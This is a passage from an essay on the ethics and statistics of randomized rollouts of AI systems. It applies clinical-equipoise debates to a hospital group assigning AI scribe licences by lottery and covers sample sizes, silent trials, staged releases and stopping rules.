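Freedman kept Fried's assumption that a researcher owes a participant what a doctor owes a patient. Franklin Miller and Howard Brody attacked that assumption in *A critique of clinical equipoise* (2003) and *Clinical Equipoise and the Incoherence of Research Ethics* (2007). They argue that no good doctor chooses a patient's treatment by tossing a coin or hands over a pill without knowing what is in it. Personal care requires individual judgment even when both treatments are acceptable. If trials had to follow the ethics of treatment, every blinded randomized trial would be wrong. Miller and Brody conclude that, since many such trials are plainly permissible, research must have its own ethics.

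Miller and Brody also argue that equipoise combines two separate principles, that a trial needs an open question worth answering and that nobody in a trial should receive something known to be worse than standard care. Testing a new antidepressant against a placebo satisfies the first, because nobody knows whether the drug beats the placebo, but violates the second, because effective antidepressants already exist. Miller and Brody think some trials of this kind are acceptable, since researchers already take blood samples that don't benefit participants and justify the small risk by the value of the knowledge. They would replace equipoise with a rule against exploitation, under which researchers seeking knowledge to benefit future patients may not impose excessive risks on participants or override their rights.

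*Does clinical equipoise apply to cluster randomized trials in health research?* (Binik, Weijer and colleagues, 2011) sets out the reply that Weijer had developed with Paul Miller. Some norms, such as the prohibition of fraud, apply to very different activities, so the difference between research and treatment does not show that they share no duties. A doctor is also still a doctor when her patient joins a trial, and it would be strange to ask her to disregard that. Weijer and Miller add a "clinical judgment principle" that forbids a doctor to enrol or keep a patient in a trial if she judges this medically irresponsible and her evidence would probably convince her colleagues.

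*In the Literature* (2004), a commentary in the American Medical Association's ethics journal, questions whether a doctor can satisfy both standards. When the profession is undecided, a doctor who judges independently of it has to rely on the same weak grounds that made Fried's version unreliable. Requiring evidence that would convince her colleagues removes most of this difficulty, because it limits her to facts about the particular patient that other doctors would accept.

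Neither side's position rules out the hospital group's lottery for AI scribes, which doesn't replace any doctor's judgment about a patient. The clinical judgment principle does apply to the doctors who use the scribe. A doctor who notices that the scribe keeps misrecording what a patient with slurred speech says must be free to switch it off, even if the lottery assigned it.

### Deployers who are nobody's doctor

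If equipoise follows from a doctor's duty to her patient, it is unclear why it should bind a hospital's head office, a ministry or a software company. Binik and colleagues address this problem for cluster trials, where researchers may never meet a patient. They derive the requirement from the state's duties. Citizens who volunteer for research contribute to a public good and trust the state to protect them in return. The state protects them through research ethics committees, which review a trial before doctors approach any patients. On this view, people in a control group who receive ordinary care are not wronged as long as informed experts would disagree about which option is better.

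The argument starts from citizens who volunteer, so it doesn't cover the many people in cluster trials who have not volunteered and may not know that a trial is under way. They seem to have a stronger claim to protection than volunteers, though not one based on an exchange. The argument also relies on ethics committees, but a company that tests a product outside regulated research may never have to go before one.

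Promising the control group later access, a common defence of staged release, does not remove the need for doubt about whether the system helps. Binik and colleagues also argue that if it is wrong to withhold something, it is unclear why withholding it for a while should be permissible. Some people never get their turn, such as patients who leave intensive care before their ward adopts the new practice. Likewise, doctors in the control group may receive the scribe after three months, but a patient who came only once, in the second week, will have had his consultation without it.

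Douglas MacKay's *The Ethics of Public Policy RCTs* (2018) bases equipoise differently, on what governments owe their residents. He argues that a government has duties of justice to provide such things as health care, education and housing, and should therefore adopt the most effective proven policy that respects people's rights and that it could afford if it raised and spent money justly. Under his principle of "policy equipoise", a government may run or authorise a trial only if every group receives something that experts reasonably think may be as good as that policy, or know to be better. Picchio, in *What role should equipoise play in experimental development economics?*, defends the same principle for trials in poor countries, where he finds the clinical version hard to apply.

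The standard is therefore what people should have, which may be more than they have now. In 2010 New York City randomized 415 households at risk of homelessness, giving 208 of them help such as payment of rent arrears and refusing it to the other 207. Critics objected that the programme was already known to work. The city could not afford to help every eligible household, so the trial did not increase the number it turned away. For MacKay, the trial still violated policy equipoise if experts could not reasonably doubt that the programme worked and a just budget would have covered everyone. He leaves open whether those conditions held.

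MacKay allows some trials that fall below this standard. Suppose a health ministry wants to test an AI triage assistant in a district without enough doctors. Everyone agrees that more doctors would be better, but the assistant may be better than what residents have now. The trial could be permissible on balance if no other design would give good evidence, no participant gets something known to be worse than the present service, more doctors are unlikely to arrive soon, and the ministry will probably adopt the assistant if it works. MacKay still thinks the participants are wronged, because the government owes them more, but the value of the research can outweigh that wrong.

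*Government Policy Experiments and the Ethics of Randomization* (MacKay, 2020) points out that random assignment in a policy trial distributes benefits as well as producing knowledge. If the hospital group can pay for only 80 licences this year, 320 doctors will go without one no matter how it allocates them. A lottery is then a fair way to share the licences, even if the managers are confident that the scribe works.

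MacKay's principle covers only trials that a government runs, funds or authorizes and that bear on justice, which a trial of traffic rules does not. It would apply to a public employment agency that randomizes an AI adviser, but not to a shop that randomizes its recommendations. A company outside the principle still has ordinary duties to its customers. It may withhold an improved writing assistant from half of them, even if it is sure the new version is better, because it did not owe them the improvement, but it may not assign half of them a version that it expects to hurt them. Outside medicine and government, then, a deployer needs real doubt that the system will harm the people who get it, but much less doubt that it would benefit the people who wait.

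### Confident developers, divided clinicians, uninformed users

People rarely have the same doubts about a new AI system. Its developers may be confident, clinicians may be divided, and most of the people it affects may never have heard of it.

Developers usually base their confidence on accuracy tests. Genin and Grote's *Randomised Controlled Trials in Medical AI* describes growing concern that such tests overstate the benefits. Most studies of medical AI are done outside the clinic with old records, and most measure proxies for the outcomes patients care about.

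In vitro fertilisation, for example, often produces several embryos, and the clinic has to choose one to transfer. *Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence to Select Embryos in In Vitro Fertilization* (Afnan, Rudin and colleagues, 2021) examined the evidence for AI models that make this choice. One model scored 0.93 on a common measure of accuracy, which means that 93% of the time it would rank an embryo that led to a fetal heartbeat above one that did not. But most of the unsuccessful embryos in the test were so poor that embryologists would have discarded them at a glance. The score is therefore little evidence that the model can choose among good embryos, which is the choice the clinic needs help with.

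Afnan and colleagues concluded that clinics should not adopt the models before randomized trials, and nobody had published any at the time. Yet they found it very hard to tell whether equipoise existed, because nobody had settled whether embryologists would use the model for every choice or only the hard ones, or whether they would always follow it. Experts cannot usefully disagree about a treatment that nobody has defined. Opaque models add to the difficulty because embryologists cannot check their reasoning. Opacity does not rule out a trial, though. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* points out that a randomized trial can show that a system helps even if nobody can explain how it works. Opacity makes a model harder to judge beforehand, which is more reason to test it, provided the clinic first decides how its staff will use it.

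In Freedman's view, a developer's confidence does not end equipoise unless its evidence would convince experts with no stake in the product, and a developer cannot create equipoise alone. He thought it unethical to test laetrile, a quack cancer remedy, because no experts supported it, even though its adherents pressed hard for trials. Private evidence is a harder case. Binik and colleagues say equipoise depends on whether experts would disagree if the evidence were widely known. Suppose a vendor has unpublished results showing that its scribe often leaves allergies out of notes. Doctors who have not seen the results may sincerely disagree about the scribe, but the vendor cannot claim equipoise based on a disagreement caused by its own secrecy.

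Freedman had in mind clinicians who disagree on the basis of good information, but clinicians' opinions can diverge from the evidence. Dewar and colleagues describe a dispute about thrombectomy, the removal of a blood clot from an artery in the brain after a stroke. Many doctors had come to regard it as standard treatment, and some thought it unethical to enrol patients in further trials, although three well-conducted trials had found no benefit over standard care. Later trials did find a large benefit, but the enthusiasts could not have shown it at the time. A deployer should therefore give more weight to what informed people would conclude from the evidence than to how many people hold each opinion.

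Users who know nothing about a system are not in equipoise, because they have no view that could be balanced. If ignorance counted, a company could gain permission to experiment by keeping users uninformed. Users' values do matter, for example in deciding whether a doctor's full attention is worth a small risk of a mistake in the notes. The philosopher Arthur Schafer suggested that a patient's values can restore equipoise when the doctor has a preference. Freedman replied that a patient's consent does not make it right for a doctor to offer treatment she considers inferior. Schafer's suggestion works better when experts agree on the facts and patients differ over which side effects they would rather have.

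### Doubt about minutes and doubt about patients

Experts may be sure that an AI scribe saves time and still disagree about whether it makes patients safer. Freedman's account gives a reason to treat the disagreement about safety as decisive. Clinicians choose between treatments by weighing effectiveness, side effects and many other factors together, so equipoise depends on whether they disagree about the scribe overall. If they are divided over whether it leads to missed allergies, equipoise remains even when they are sure it saves time. Doubt about the time saved would not justify a trial of a scribe that everyone considers dangerous.

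Freedman's other condition is that a trial must be able to settle the dispute. If clinicians disagree about missed allergies and the hospital measures only the time spent on notes, it would be randomizing patients' care because of a doubt that its trial cannot resolve. The hospital has to measure something that both sides accept as a sign of safety. For an AI system that schedules meeting rooms, doubt about the process is enough, because the time saved is the whole benefit and nobody expects serious harm.

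A successful pilot may not resolve the uncertainty that matters for a wider rollout. *Policy equipoise and ethical implementation experiments* considers policies that officials want to extend after a successful small trial. Experts can agree that such a policy works under favourable conditions and still reasonably disagree about its effects in routine, large-scale use. The hospital group would be in this position if ten keen doctors had used the scribe without trouble.

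### What finding out is worth

Equipoise protects the people in a trial from being assigned an option that is expected to be worse for them, but it does not measure how much the knowledge is worth to everyone else. *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam, 2024) describes the choice of an evaluation as a trade-off, in which a team picks the test with the highest expected value of information after subtracting the expected ethical harm and the expected cost. The framework is a way to organise the problem and does not supply numbers.

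Suppose a system will affect *N* people, once each. With probability *p* it is good and gives each of them one unit of benefit. Otherwise it does each of them *h* units of harm. The deployer will release the system to everyone unless it chooses to run a randomized comparison first. In a comparison, *n* people get the system, another *n* form the control group, and the rest lose nothing by waiting. The comparison shows with certainty whether the system is good, and the deployer then gives it to those who were waiting or drops it.

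Compared with immediate release, the comparison has one cost. If the system is good, the *n* people in the control group miss the benefit, an expected loss of *np*. But if the system is bad, everyone except the *n* people who tried it escapes the harm, an expected saving of (*N* − *n*)(1 − *p*)*h*. Comparing first is better when the saving exceeds the loss:

*n* < *N*(1 − *p*)*h* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)*h*)

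When the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit (*h* = 1), the limit is (1 − *p*)*N*. For a million people, this gives the following values.

| Confidence that the system is good | Largest worthwhile group in each arm | Expected value of release to all | Expected value of comparing first with 1,000 in each arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 400,000 | 200,000 | 599,000 |
| 90% | 100,000 | 800,000 | 899,000 |
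| 99% | 10,000 | 980,000 | 989,000 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 998,000 | 998,000 |

A deployer can therefore have good reason to run a comparison even when nearly certain that the system is beneficial. At 99% confidence, a comparison with 1,000 people in each arm is worth 9,000 units more than immediate release. The largest comparison worth running shrinks as confidence grows and expands as the possible harm grows. If the system might do ten times as much harm as good, the maximum at 99% confidence rises from 10,000 people in each arm to about 92,000. The maximum also depends on how many people the system affects. With 400 doctors instead of a million users, it is four doctors in each arm at 99% confidence and equal stakes, which is too few to learn anything.

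If the deployer is pessimistic enough that it would otherwise withhold the system, comparing first is better than withholding when *n* is below *Np* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)*h*). At equal stakes, the comparison can be as large for a deployer who is 60% sure that the system is bad as for one who is 60% sure that it is good. The limit on its size is highest when good and bad seem equally likely, and it falls gradually as either becomes more likely. *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, on trials that change the odds of assignment as results arrive, also disputes that equipoise requires equal probabilities. *Uncertainty and novel clinical trial designs in oncology* goes further and argues that equipoise is a less useful guide for such designs than for conventional trials.

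The calculation adds gains and losses across people, which a doctor is not permitted to do with her own patients. At 99% confidence, each person in the control group gives up an expected 0.98 units so that others can benefit from the result. Gupta and colleagues warn that such an average can hide which people or groups are harmed. The statistician Paul Meier thought that most people would willingly give up a modest expected gain to learn something valuable. Freedman called proposals like his "frank counsels of desperation", because they abandon the patient's claim to the best available treatment. Freedman's objection is strong when a doctor would withhold a cancer drug, but weak when a company would delay a better spelling checker.

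Miller and Brody's framework fits the calculation best. Under it, a deployer can use the expected values to decide whether a comparison is worth running, and treat protections for individuals as limits that no total expected benefit can override. Those limits matter most for severe or irreversible harm, which the example excludes by assuming that the deployer can withdraw the system in time.

### Imperfect evidence and short product lives

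Real comparisons can give the wrong answer. Suppose a trial has a 5% chance of failing a good system and a 20% chance of passing a bad one. A deployer who starts out 60% confident that the system is good should be only about 9% confident if it fails, and should drop it. A deployer who starts out 99% confident should still be 86% confident after the same result. If the possible harm equals the possible benefit, this second deployer should release the system whatever the result, so the trial can't change the decision. With these error rates and equal stakes, a trial stops being useful at about 94% confidence. If the possible harm is ten times the possible benefit, a trial remains useful up to about 99.4%.

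A deployer can reduce the errors by enrolling more people, but may then exceed the limit in the table. Detecting a rise in serious mistakes from one to two per 1,000 people takes about 18,500 people in each arm at the error rates above. That is well within the limit of 400,000 for a deployer who is 60% confident about a system for a million people, but nearly twice the limit for one who is 99% confident. When harms are rare, a trial large enough to be informative may therefore be too large to be worthwhile for a very confident deployer.

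When people would use a system for months or years, waiting also means losing some of the benefit it might bring. Let *d* be the share of the system's useful life that the comparison takes up. If a few people take part and everyone else waits, comparing first is better roughly when *pd* is less than (1 − *p*)*h*. At equal stakes, the comparison can take up to two-thirds of the system's life at 60% confidence, one-ninth at 90%, and about one-hundredth at 99%. At 99%, that is about 11 days for a product that lasts three years and less than three days for one that lasts nine months.

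A confident deployer can avoid most of this loss by making only the control group wait. Suppose it is 99% confident that the system is good, releases it to 990,000 people and holds it back from a random 10,000 for the first six months of a three-year life. At equal stakes, the control group loses an expected 1,650 units by waiting, while being able to withdraw a bad system after six months saves an expected 8,350. If the 990,000 had to wait instead, they would lose about 163,000 units and the delay would save only about 10,000. But if the system is bad, almost everyone has it for six months, so this arrangement is suitable only when the possible harms are mild and reversible.

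The hospital's findings may also remain useful after the version it tested is replaced. If a trial shows that tired doctors sign drafts without reading them, that probably applies to the next version too. The relevant period is how long the result will guide decisions, which can be longer or shorter than the life of the product.

### When users will not go back

A comparison also needs people who are willing to go without the system, and they can become unwilling while its effects are still uncertain. An example is METR's second study of programmers, which began in August 2025 with 10 developers from the original trial and 47 new ones. The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one.

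METR reported in February 2026 that this design no longer gave a reliable answer. Some developers refused to join or held back tasks, and some were less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. One finished none of those tasks. Another admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Among developers who returned from the first study, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more. For new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off. From its interviews and surveys, METR concluded that the main cause was that developers now expected more from AI.

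The missing tasks were probably the ones on which AI helps most. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the data and estimated that AI sped up tasks by 6% on average overall. The estimate was 12% for tasks that developers had expected to go much faster with AI before they knew the random assignment. This fits METR's explanation, although it comes from the same small and incomplete set of tasks.

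Users' beliefs can end the period in which a randomized rollout is possible, whether or not those beliefs are correct. METR's developers refused to work without AI while the size of its effect was still uncertain, and developers in the earlier trial had been confident and wrong. Freedman described a breast cancer trial that failed in a similar way because too few patients enrolled, and the investigators attributed much of the trouble to doctors who already had a preference. Clinical equipoise can survive such preferences in theory, but people may still refuse to take part.

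A control group also shows something different once people already have the tool. In the trial reported in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), which took place inside one company, all the developers already had access to the AI features under test, so those in the control group had to switch them off. A trial like this measures what happens when people lose a tool they may have built habits around, which can differ from what would have happened if they had never had it.

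METR is considering several ways to continue, such as shorter experiments with better pay, or fixed tasks that developers cannot choose. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but would probably drive away even more of those who dislike working without AI.

Randomizing is easier before anyone depends on the system. The medical researcher Thomas Chalmers recommended randomizing from the first patient, so that no early results could disturb equipoise. Freedman objected that doctors often need some uncontrolled experience first, to settle matters such as the dose. Software deployers need such experience too, as UW Health found when a template change ruined the accuracy of its scribe's diagnosis codes. The best time to randomize is after the deployer has fixed the obvious faults and before users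 have reorganized their work around the tool. In British general practice, where AI scribes are already widespread, that time may be passing, although practices could still randomize between one scribe and another. The hospital group has not yet given its doctors a scribe, so it can still assign the first licences by lot without taking a scribe away from anyone.

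## How a randomized rollout is designed, staged and stopped

Before the hospital group assigns its first scribe licences by lot, the managers have to decide what to check in advance, whether to randomize patients, doctors or clinics, how many they need, and which results would end the comparison early. A reasonable plan has four stages:

| Stage | Who uses the scribe | What the managers learn |
|---|---|---|
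| Shadow mode, four weeks | Nobody | Whether the scribe works on the group's own consultations |
| First stage, two weeks | Ten doctors | Whether anything goes badly wrong in use |
| Comparison, three months | 195 of the other 390 doctors, chosen by lot | What difference the scribe makes |
| Release or withdrawal | Everyone or nobody | Whether the effect lasts, if they keep a small control group |

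### Shadow mode and the first users

Shadow mode, which medical researchers call a silent trial, can expose failures that tests on old records miss. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which ones have an obstruction that will need surgery. On old images, the model scored 0.90 on the accuracy measure described earlier for embryo selection. A score of 0.5 on that measure is no better than chance. A research team in Toronto then ran the model on new patients and recorded its predictions without showing them to the clinicians. The score fell to 0.50, and the model flagged every kidney as obstructed.

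The team first suspected that the new patients were too different, since they were younger and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right. Adding age and side to the model raised the score only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format. The team had trained the model on JPEG images, and the new ones included PNG files. Saving the new images as JPEGs raised the score to 0.85, and the retrained model scored 0.91 on a further set of patients.

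Shadow mode is also relatively easy to approve. According to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, British hospital trusts could treat a shadow-mode test of an X-ray system as a service evaluation because it did not change anyone's care. But as *High Time for Pathology AI* points out, a shadow-mode test cannot directly show that a system reduces workload or reporting time.

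Many silent trials also measure too little. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 trials published between 2015 and 2025. Most reported technical accuracy scores, but far fewer checked the output against what was true of the patients. Melissa McCradden, who co-wrote the review, says in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that she would like silent trials to become mandatory. For the scribe, reviewers could compare a sample of drafts with the recordings and count the omissions. They should also count the omissions in the doctors' own notes, so they can tell whether the scribe's rate is high.

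Ten doctors then use the scribe with patients. They can be volunteers, because the purpose is to find faults, not to measure an effect. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact Requires Expanding and Strengthening Evaluation Standards* (Wilder and Zhou, 2025) explains that the strength of a pilot is its flexibility. Researchers can change the system and what they measure as they go, but for that reason the data rarely support conclusions about effectiveness. The ten doctors should therefore stay out of the later comparison.

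A pilot that finds no problems is only weak evidence of safety. At the earlier assumed rate of 1,000 notes per doctor in three months, ten doctors write about 1,500 notes in two weeks. If the scribe omits an allergy from one note in 5,000, there is a 74% chance that none of those 1,500 notes will have this error.

### Patients, doctors or clinics

The managers could randomize by patient, doctor or clinic. Genin and Grote argue that this choice matters when few doctors take part, and several of the early trials they reviewed had between four and eight. Suppose a trial has three senior and three junior doctors, and three of the six are randomly chosen to get an AI assistant. The chance that all the senior doctors end up in the same group is one in ten, and the effect of AI could not then be separated from the effect of experience.

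Genin and Grote recommend assigning patients to doctors first, then drawing lots to decide whether the AI is used for each pair of doctor and patient. Researchers can then compare each doctor's work with and without the AI. This design risks spillover. A doctor who learns from the scribe to record allergies under a separate heading may start doing so in all her notes, and the comparison would understate the benefit. The hospital group can randomize doctors instead, because with 390 of them, chance is unlikely to put most of the experienced ones in the same arm of the trial. A practice with six doctors would do better to randomize within each doctor's list of patients.

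### How many patients the comparison needs

Suppose that 2.0% of visits lead to a bad outcome, such as an emergency admission within a week, and the managers want to be able to detect a fall to 1.5%. Statisticians call each side of a comparison an arm. The number of patients needed in each arm depends on how often the managers are willing to be wrong. A 5% significance level means that if the scribe makes no difference, they have a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that it does. A power of 80% means that if the scribe does cut bad outcomes to 1.5%, they have an 80% chance of detecting this. With *p*₁ and *p*₂ for the two rates, the standard formula is:

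*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The term in square brackets measures how much outcomes vary by chance. The formula gives about 10,800 patients per arm. Because it divides by the square of the difference, detecting a fall half as large would take roughly four times as many patients.

This calculation treats patients as independent, but patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes, because some doctors are more careful than others or see sicker people. The intraclass correlation measures this similarity. A value of 0.01 means that differences between doctors account for 1% of all the variation in outcomes. When doctors are the units of randomization, the trial needs more patients by a factor called the design effect, where *m* is the number of patients per doctor and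 ρ is the intraclass correlation:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

With 91 patients per doctor and a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 1 + 90 × 0.01 = 1.9. The trial then needs about 20,500 patients, or 225 doctors, per arm. The hospital group has fewer than the 450 doctors needed for both arms.

A longer trial needs fewer doctors, but only down to a limit. If each doctor sees 1,000 patients, the design effect rises to about 11, and the trial needs some 119,000 patients per arm but only 119 doctors. No trial length can reduce this below 108 doctors per arm (10,800 × 0.01), because more patients of the same doctors provide no information about other doctors. The planned three months with 195 doctors per arm is therefore enough, but randomizing the twenty clinics instead would not be. With ten clinics per arm and the same correlation within clinics, even an unlimited number of patients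 would reveal a change only if bad outcomes roughly doubled. Correlations within clinics can be lower than this, and data from before the trial can improve precision, so the managers should use their own records to estimate the correlation and the gain in precision.

An undersized trial can mislead as well as waste effort. A marketing study with 919 visits reported that rounding the corners of buttons on a website raised clicks by 55%. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the same idea on three commercial websites with about two to three million users each. Clicks rose by between 0.16% and 0.73%, and none of the increases was statistically significant. Only a large measured difference can reach significance in a small trial, so significant results from small trials often exaggerate the true effect.

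### Widening the release

In a phased release, software companies call the successive groups of users "rings". The first rings are usually the company's own staff, followed by outsiders who opt in. Engineers watch measures such as the crash rate after each update. These measures vary from day to day, so such monitoring can typically detect only large changes, of perhaps 10% or more, according to *Safe Velocity* (Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2019). With an A/B test inside each ring, as in Microsoft's controlled rollouts, engineers can often detect changes of less than 1%.

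Engineers at Uber randomize every stage of a rollout. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) gives an example schedule in which 1% of users get a new feature on the first day, then 5%, 20%, 50% and finally everyone. On the first day, 99% of users lack the feature, but only 1% serve as the control group. Zhao and colleagues keep the two groups the same size to avoid Simpson's paradox, in which combining several fair comparisons produces a false result.

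Suppose a hospital has 10,000 visits in a quiet month, when 1% end badly, and 10,000 in a flu month, when 3% do. Doctors use an AI scribe, which has no effect on outcomes, for 10% of visits in the quiet month and 50% in the flu month. If analysts pool the two months, 2.7% of the scribe visits end badly compared with 1.7% of the others, because a larger share of the scribe visits took place in the flu month. If doctors used the scribe for half the visits in each month, both rates would be 2%. Analysts can also avoid the error by comparing the groups within each month.

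Engineers at LinkedIn kept features in the small stages for too long. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), in *SQR*, report that an average experiment there went through four stages of about six days each. Small stages limit the damage from a bad feature but measure its effect imprecisely. The estimate is most precise when half the users have the feature. With the same total number of users, its variance is more than five times as high when only 5% have the feature.

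Keeping a rollout small can do more harm than expanding it quickly. Xu and colleagues describe a feature that lowers revenue by 1%, a loss too small to detect with 10% of users, even in two weeks. Those two weeks would lose as much revenue as 1.4 days of full release, while two days at 50% would lose only as much as one day of full release and would reveal the problem. They therefore advise going quickly to 50% once the risk looks tolerable, and staying there for at least a week because a one-day test overrepresents heavy users. When they replayed 484 past experiments under their rules, they found that reaching 50% would have taken about half as long.

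Their measure of risk multiplies the size of a feature's effect by the share of users it affects and the share about to receive it. Both shares have a minimum value, so a very harmful feature counts as too risky even if it would reach almost nobody. Hospitals need these minimums more than LinkedIn does, because no amount of saved time makes up for a patient's death from a missed allergy, while lost revenue adds up the same way whether many users or few are affected.

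### Giving every clinic the system in random order

If the vendor can train the staff of only five clinics a month, the managers could use a stepped-wedge design. All twenty clinics spend the first month without the scribe. Five clinics, chosen at random, start using it in the second month, five more in the third, and so on until all have it in the fifth. Each clinic provides data from before and after it gets the scribe, which helps when there are few clinics and they differ a lot. Clinic directors may also accept the design more readily because every clinic eventually gets the scribe.

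Its weakness is that, over the five months, the clinic-months with the scribe fall on average two months later than those without it. If note-writing time is already falling by half a minute a month for other reasons, a simple comparison would show a one-minute saving even if the scribe had no effect. Analysts can correct for this by comparing clinics in the same month, but the first month, when no clinic has the scribe, and the last, when all of them do, then provide no direct comparison. The correction assumes that events such as a flu outbreak or a new records system affect all clinics alike. The usual analysis also assumes that the scribe has its full effect at once, which is unlikely if doctors take weeks to learn how to use it.

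A stepped wedge also ends with everyone using the system, possibly before anyone has analysed the results. The managers should check for harm before each step and be willing to cancel it. If they can train staff at all the clinics at once, randomizing doctors to two equal arms will give a clearer answer.

### Changing the odds as results arrive

A trial with equal arms keeps sending half its participants to an option that may turn out to be worse. Response-adaptive randomization instead changes the odds as results come in, so that more people get the option doing better. In one version, researchers start with an urn holding one ball for each of two treatments. They draw a ball to choose each patient's treatment and put it back. After a success they add a ball for the same treatment, and after a failure they add one for the other.

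*Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* describes an early trial in critically ill babies that shifted the odds of assignment toward whichever treatment had been more successful so far. The new treatment was ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. All eleven babies who received ECMO survived, and the only baby in the control group died. Because the groups were so unequal, the result was open to dispute, and researchers later ran a second trial with fixed odds.

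The oncologist Scott Saxman argued that changing the odds of receiving each treatment during a trial breaks equipoise, the uncertainty about which treatment is better. Once the odds favour one treatment, researchers seem to prefer it, yet they continue to give some patients the other. Patients who join early also bear more of the risk than those who join later.

London (2017) replies in *Learning health systems, clinical equipoise and the ethics of response adaptive randomisation* that critics treat the odds as the beliefs of a single doctor. He imagines three groups of well-informed experts who favour treatments A, B and C respectively. In ordinary care, a patient might meet a doctor from any group, and each treatment would be acceptable. London argues that if a doctor may give the patient B outright, a trial may give it with any probability. As evidence for A accumulates, some supporters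 of B and C change their minds sooner than others. The changing odds represent the chance that a patient in an ideal health system would meet a supporter of each treatment. Equipoise lasts as long as some informed experts would still recommend each one. Early patients are not wronged either, because every participant gets a treatment that some experts consider best for them.

London argues that even if the average of all the experts' opinions now favours A, it doesn't follow that everyone should get A, because no expert is obliged to adopt that average. The average can also be irrational in ways that no individual expert's opinion is. For example, it can make the choice of treatment in New York depend on the weather in Beijing, even if every expert considers the weather irrelevant.

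London's reply rebuts the claim that unequal odds are wrong in themselves but, like Freedman's rule, doesn't specify how many experts must disagree. In a real trial, a formula also sets the odds, so they may shift before or after expert opinion does.

For the hospital group, the practical objections to changing the assignment odds are stronger than the ethical one. London notes a consensus that with only two arms, changing the odds is less efficient than keeping them equal. Changing them might help a hospital comparing four scribes with one control group. But data on note-writing time are available within days, while harm to patients may take months to appear, so the formula could assign more and more doctors to the fastest scribe before anyone learned that it left out allergies.

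### Models that change and users who adapt

A drug stays the same throughout a trial, but a vendor may update a scribe several times. The hospital can ask the vendor to freeze the version under test. This gives a clear result, but for a version that may soon be replaced, and the vendor must still fix any dangerous fault. Alternatively, the hospital can test the scribe together with its updates and accept an average result across versions. The managers should then record which version produced each note, try each update in shadow mode, and give it to all the doctors in the scribe arm on the same day. If an update changes how the scribe works, they can randomize doctors between the old version and the new one.

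Hospitals can run trials frequently when their software can do the randomizing. *Clinical deployment environments* reports that a small team at NYU Langone, a health system in New York, ran ten randomized trials in one year by varying which alerts appeared in its electronic records. Models that keep learning after release are harder to test. Genin and Grote mostly leave them aside, but warn that such a model could treat groups of patients fairly during a trial and become biased later.

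Users may also change how they respond to a system. Doctors may be unusually alert while it is new, then come to ignore it or rely on it too much. Genin and Grote recommend running trials for longer than a few weeks and tracking how the effect changes over time. They also recommend reporting results by doctors' level of experience. In a study of skin cancer diagnosis that they describe, less experienced doctors often accepted the AI's suggestion even when they had been confident of a different answer, and they benefited a great deal overall. Experienced doctors gained little. They rarely gave up a confident diagnosis to agree with the AI, and when they did, they tended to be wrong.

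Doctors in the control group may also try harder because they feel they are competing with a machine, which is known as the John Henry effect. Blinding, or hiding from the doctors which arm they are in, can reduce it. A trial of AI that finds polyps during colonoscopy tried this by giving the control group a sham system that flagged bubbles and debris. Genin and Grote object that the trial compared AI with deliberate distraction, which exaggerated the benefit and put patients at needless risk. They suggest instead giving all doctors an AI that varies at random in how much it helps, or having a hidden human expert produce the alerts for one group. Neither would suit a scribe, since doctors can see whether they have one, but the reviewers who count omissions don't need to know who wrote each note.

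Technical failures can bias a trial even when the randomization is fair. Google Health tried an AI eye test in eleven Thai clinics, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, many of them taken in poor light. Genin and Grote point out that a randomized trial counting only patients whose images were accepted would have over-represented well-equipped clinics and probably richer patients. Analysing everyone in their assigned arm, as the Los Angeles scribe trial did, avoids this. Such details matter more now that trials are common. Genin and Grote found seven completed trials, while Han, Acosta and colleagues, in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, later counted 86, of which 70 reported a positive main result.

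### Writing down the plan

Wilder and Zhou want researchers to preregister trials, which means publishing the sample size, the outcomes and the method of analysis before collecting data. Otherwise, the managers could measure twenty outcomes and report whichever one looked good. Even if the scribe had no effect on any of them, on average one of the twenty would still reach significance by chance. The plan should also name the subgroups the managers will examine, such as senior doctors or patients who need an interpreter.

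Companies often cannot publish every detail of a test. Confidentiality agreements prevented Kohavi and colleagues from preregistering details such as the number of visitors to each website, so they instead announced the smallest effect they wanted to detect and agreed beforehand how long each test would run. A hospital whose vendor contract has similar restrictions could do the same and file the full plan with its ethics committee.

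The managers should also check that the lottery worked. In a test by the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, rounding the corners of a donation box appeared to reduce donations by 15%. According to Kohavi and colleagues, a statistician noticed that a bug had caused the new version's share of the data, which should have stayed at 50%, to vary between 50% and 100%.

### When to stop, and who decides

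A stopping rule states in advance which results will end a comparison early. Without one, frequent checking produces false alarms. If managers test for a difference five times during a trial, each time at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. Sequential tests prevent this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. Zhao and colleagues checked simulated rollouts every hour for a week and still kept the false alarm rate below 5%, but only after accounting for the dependence between one person's repeated visits.

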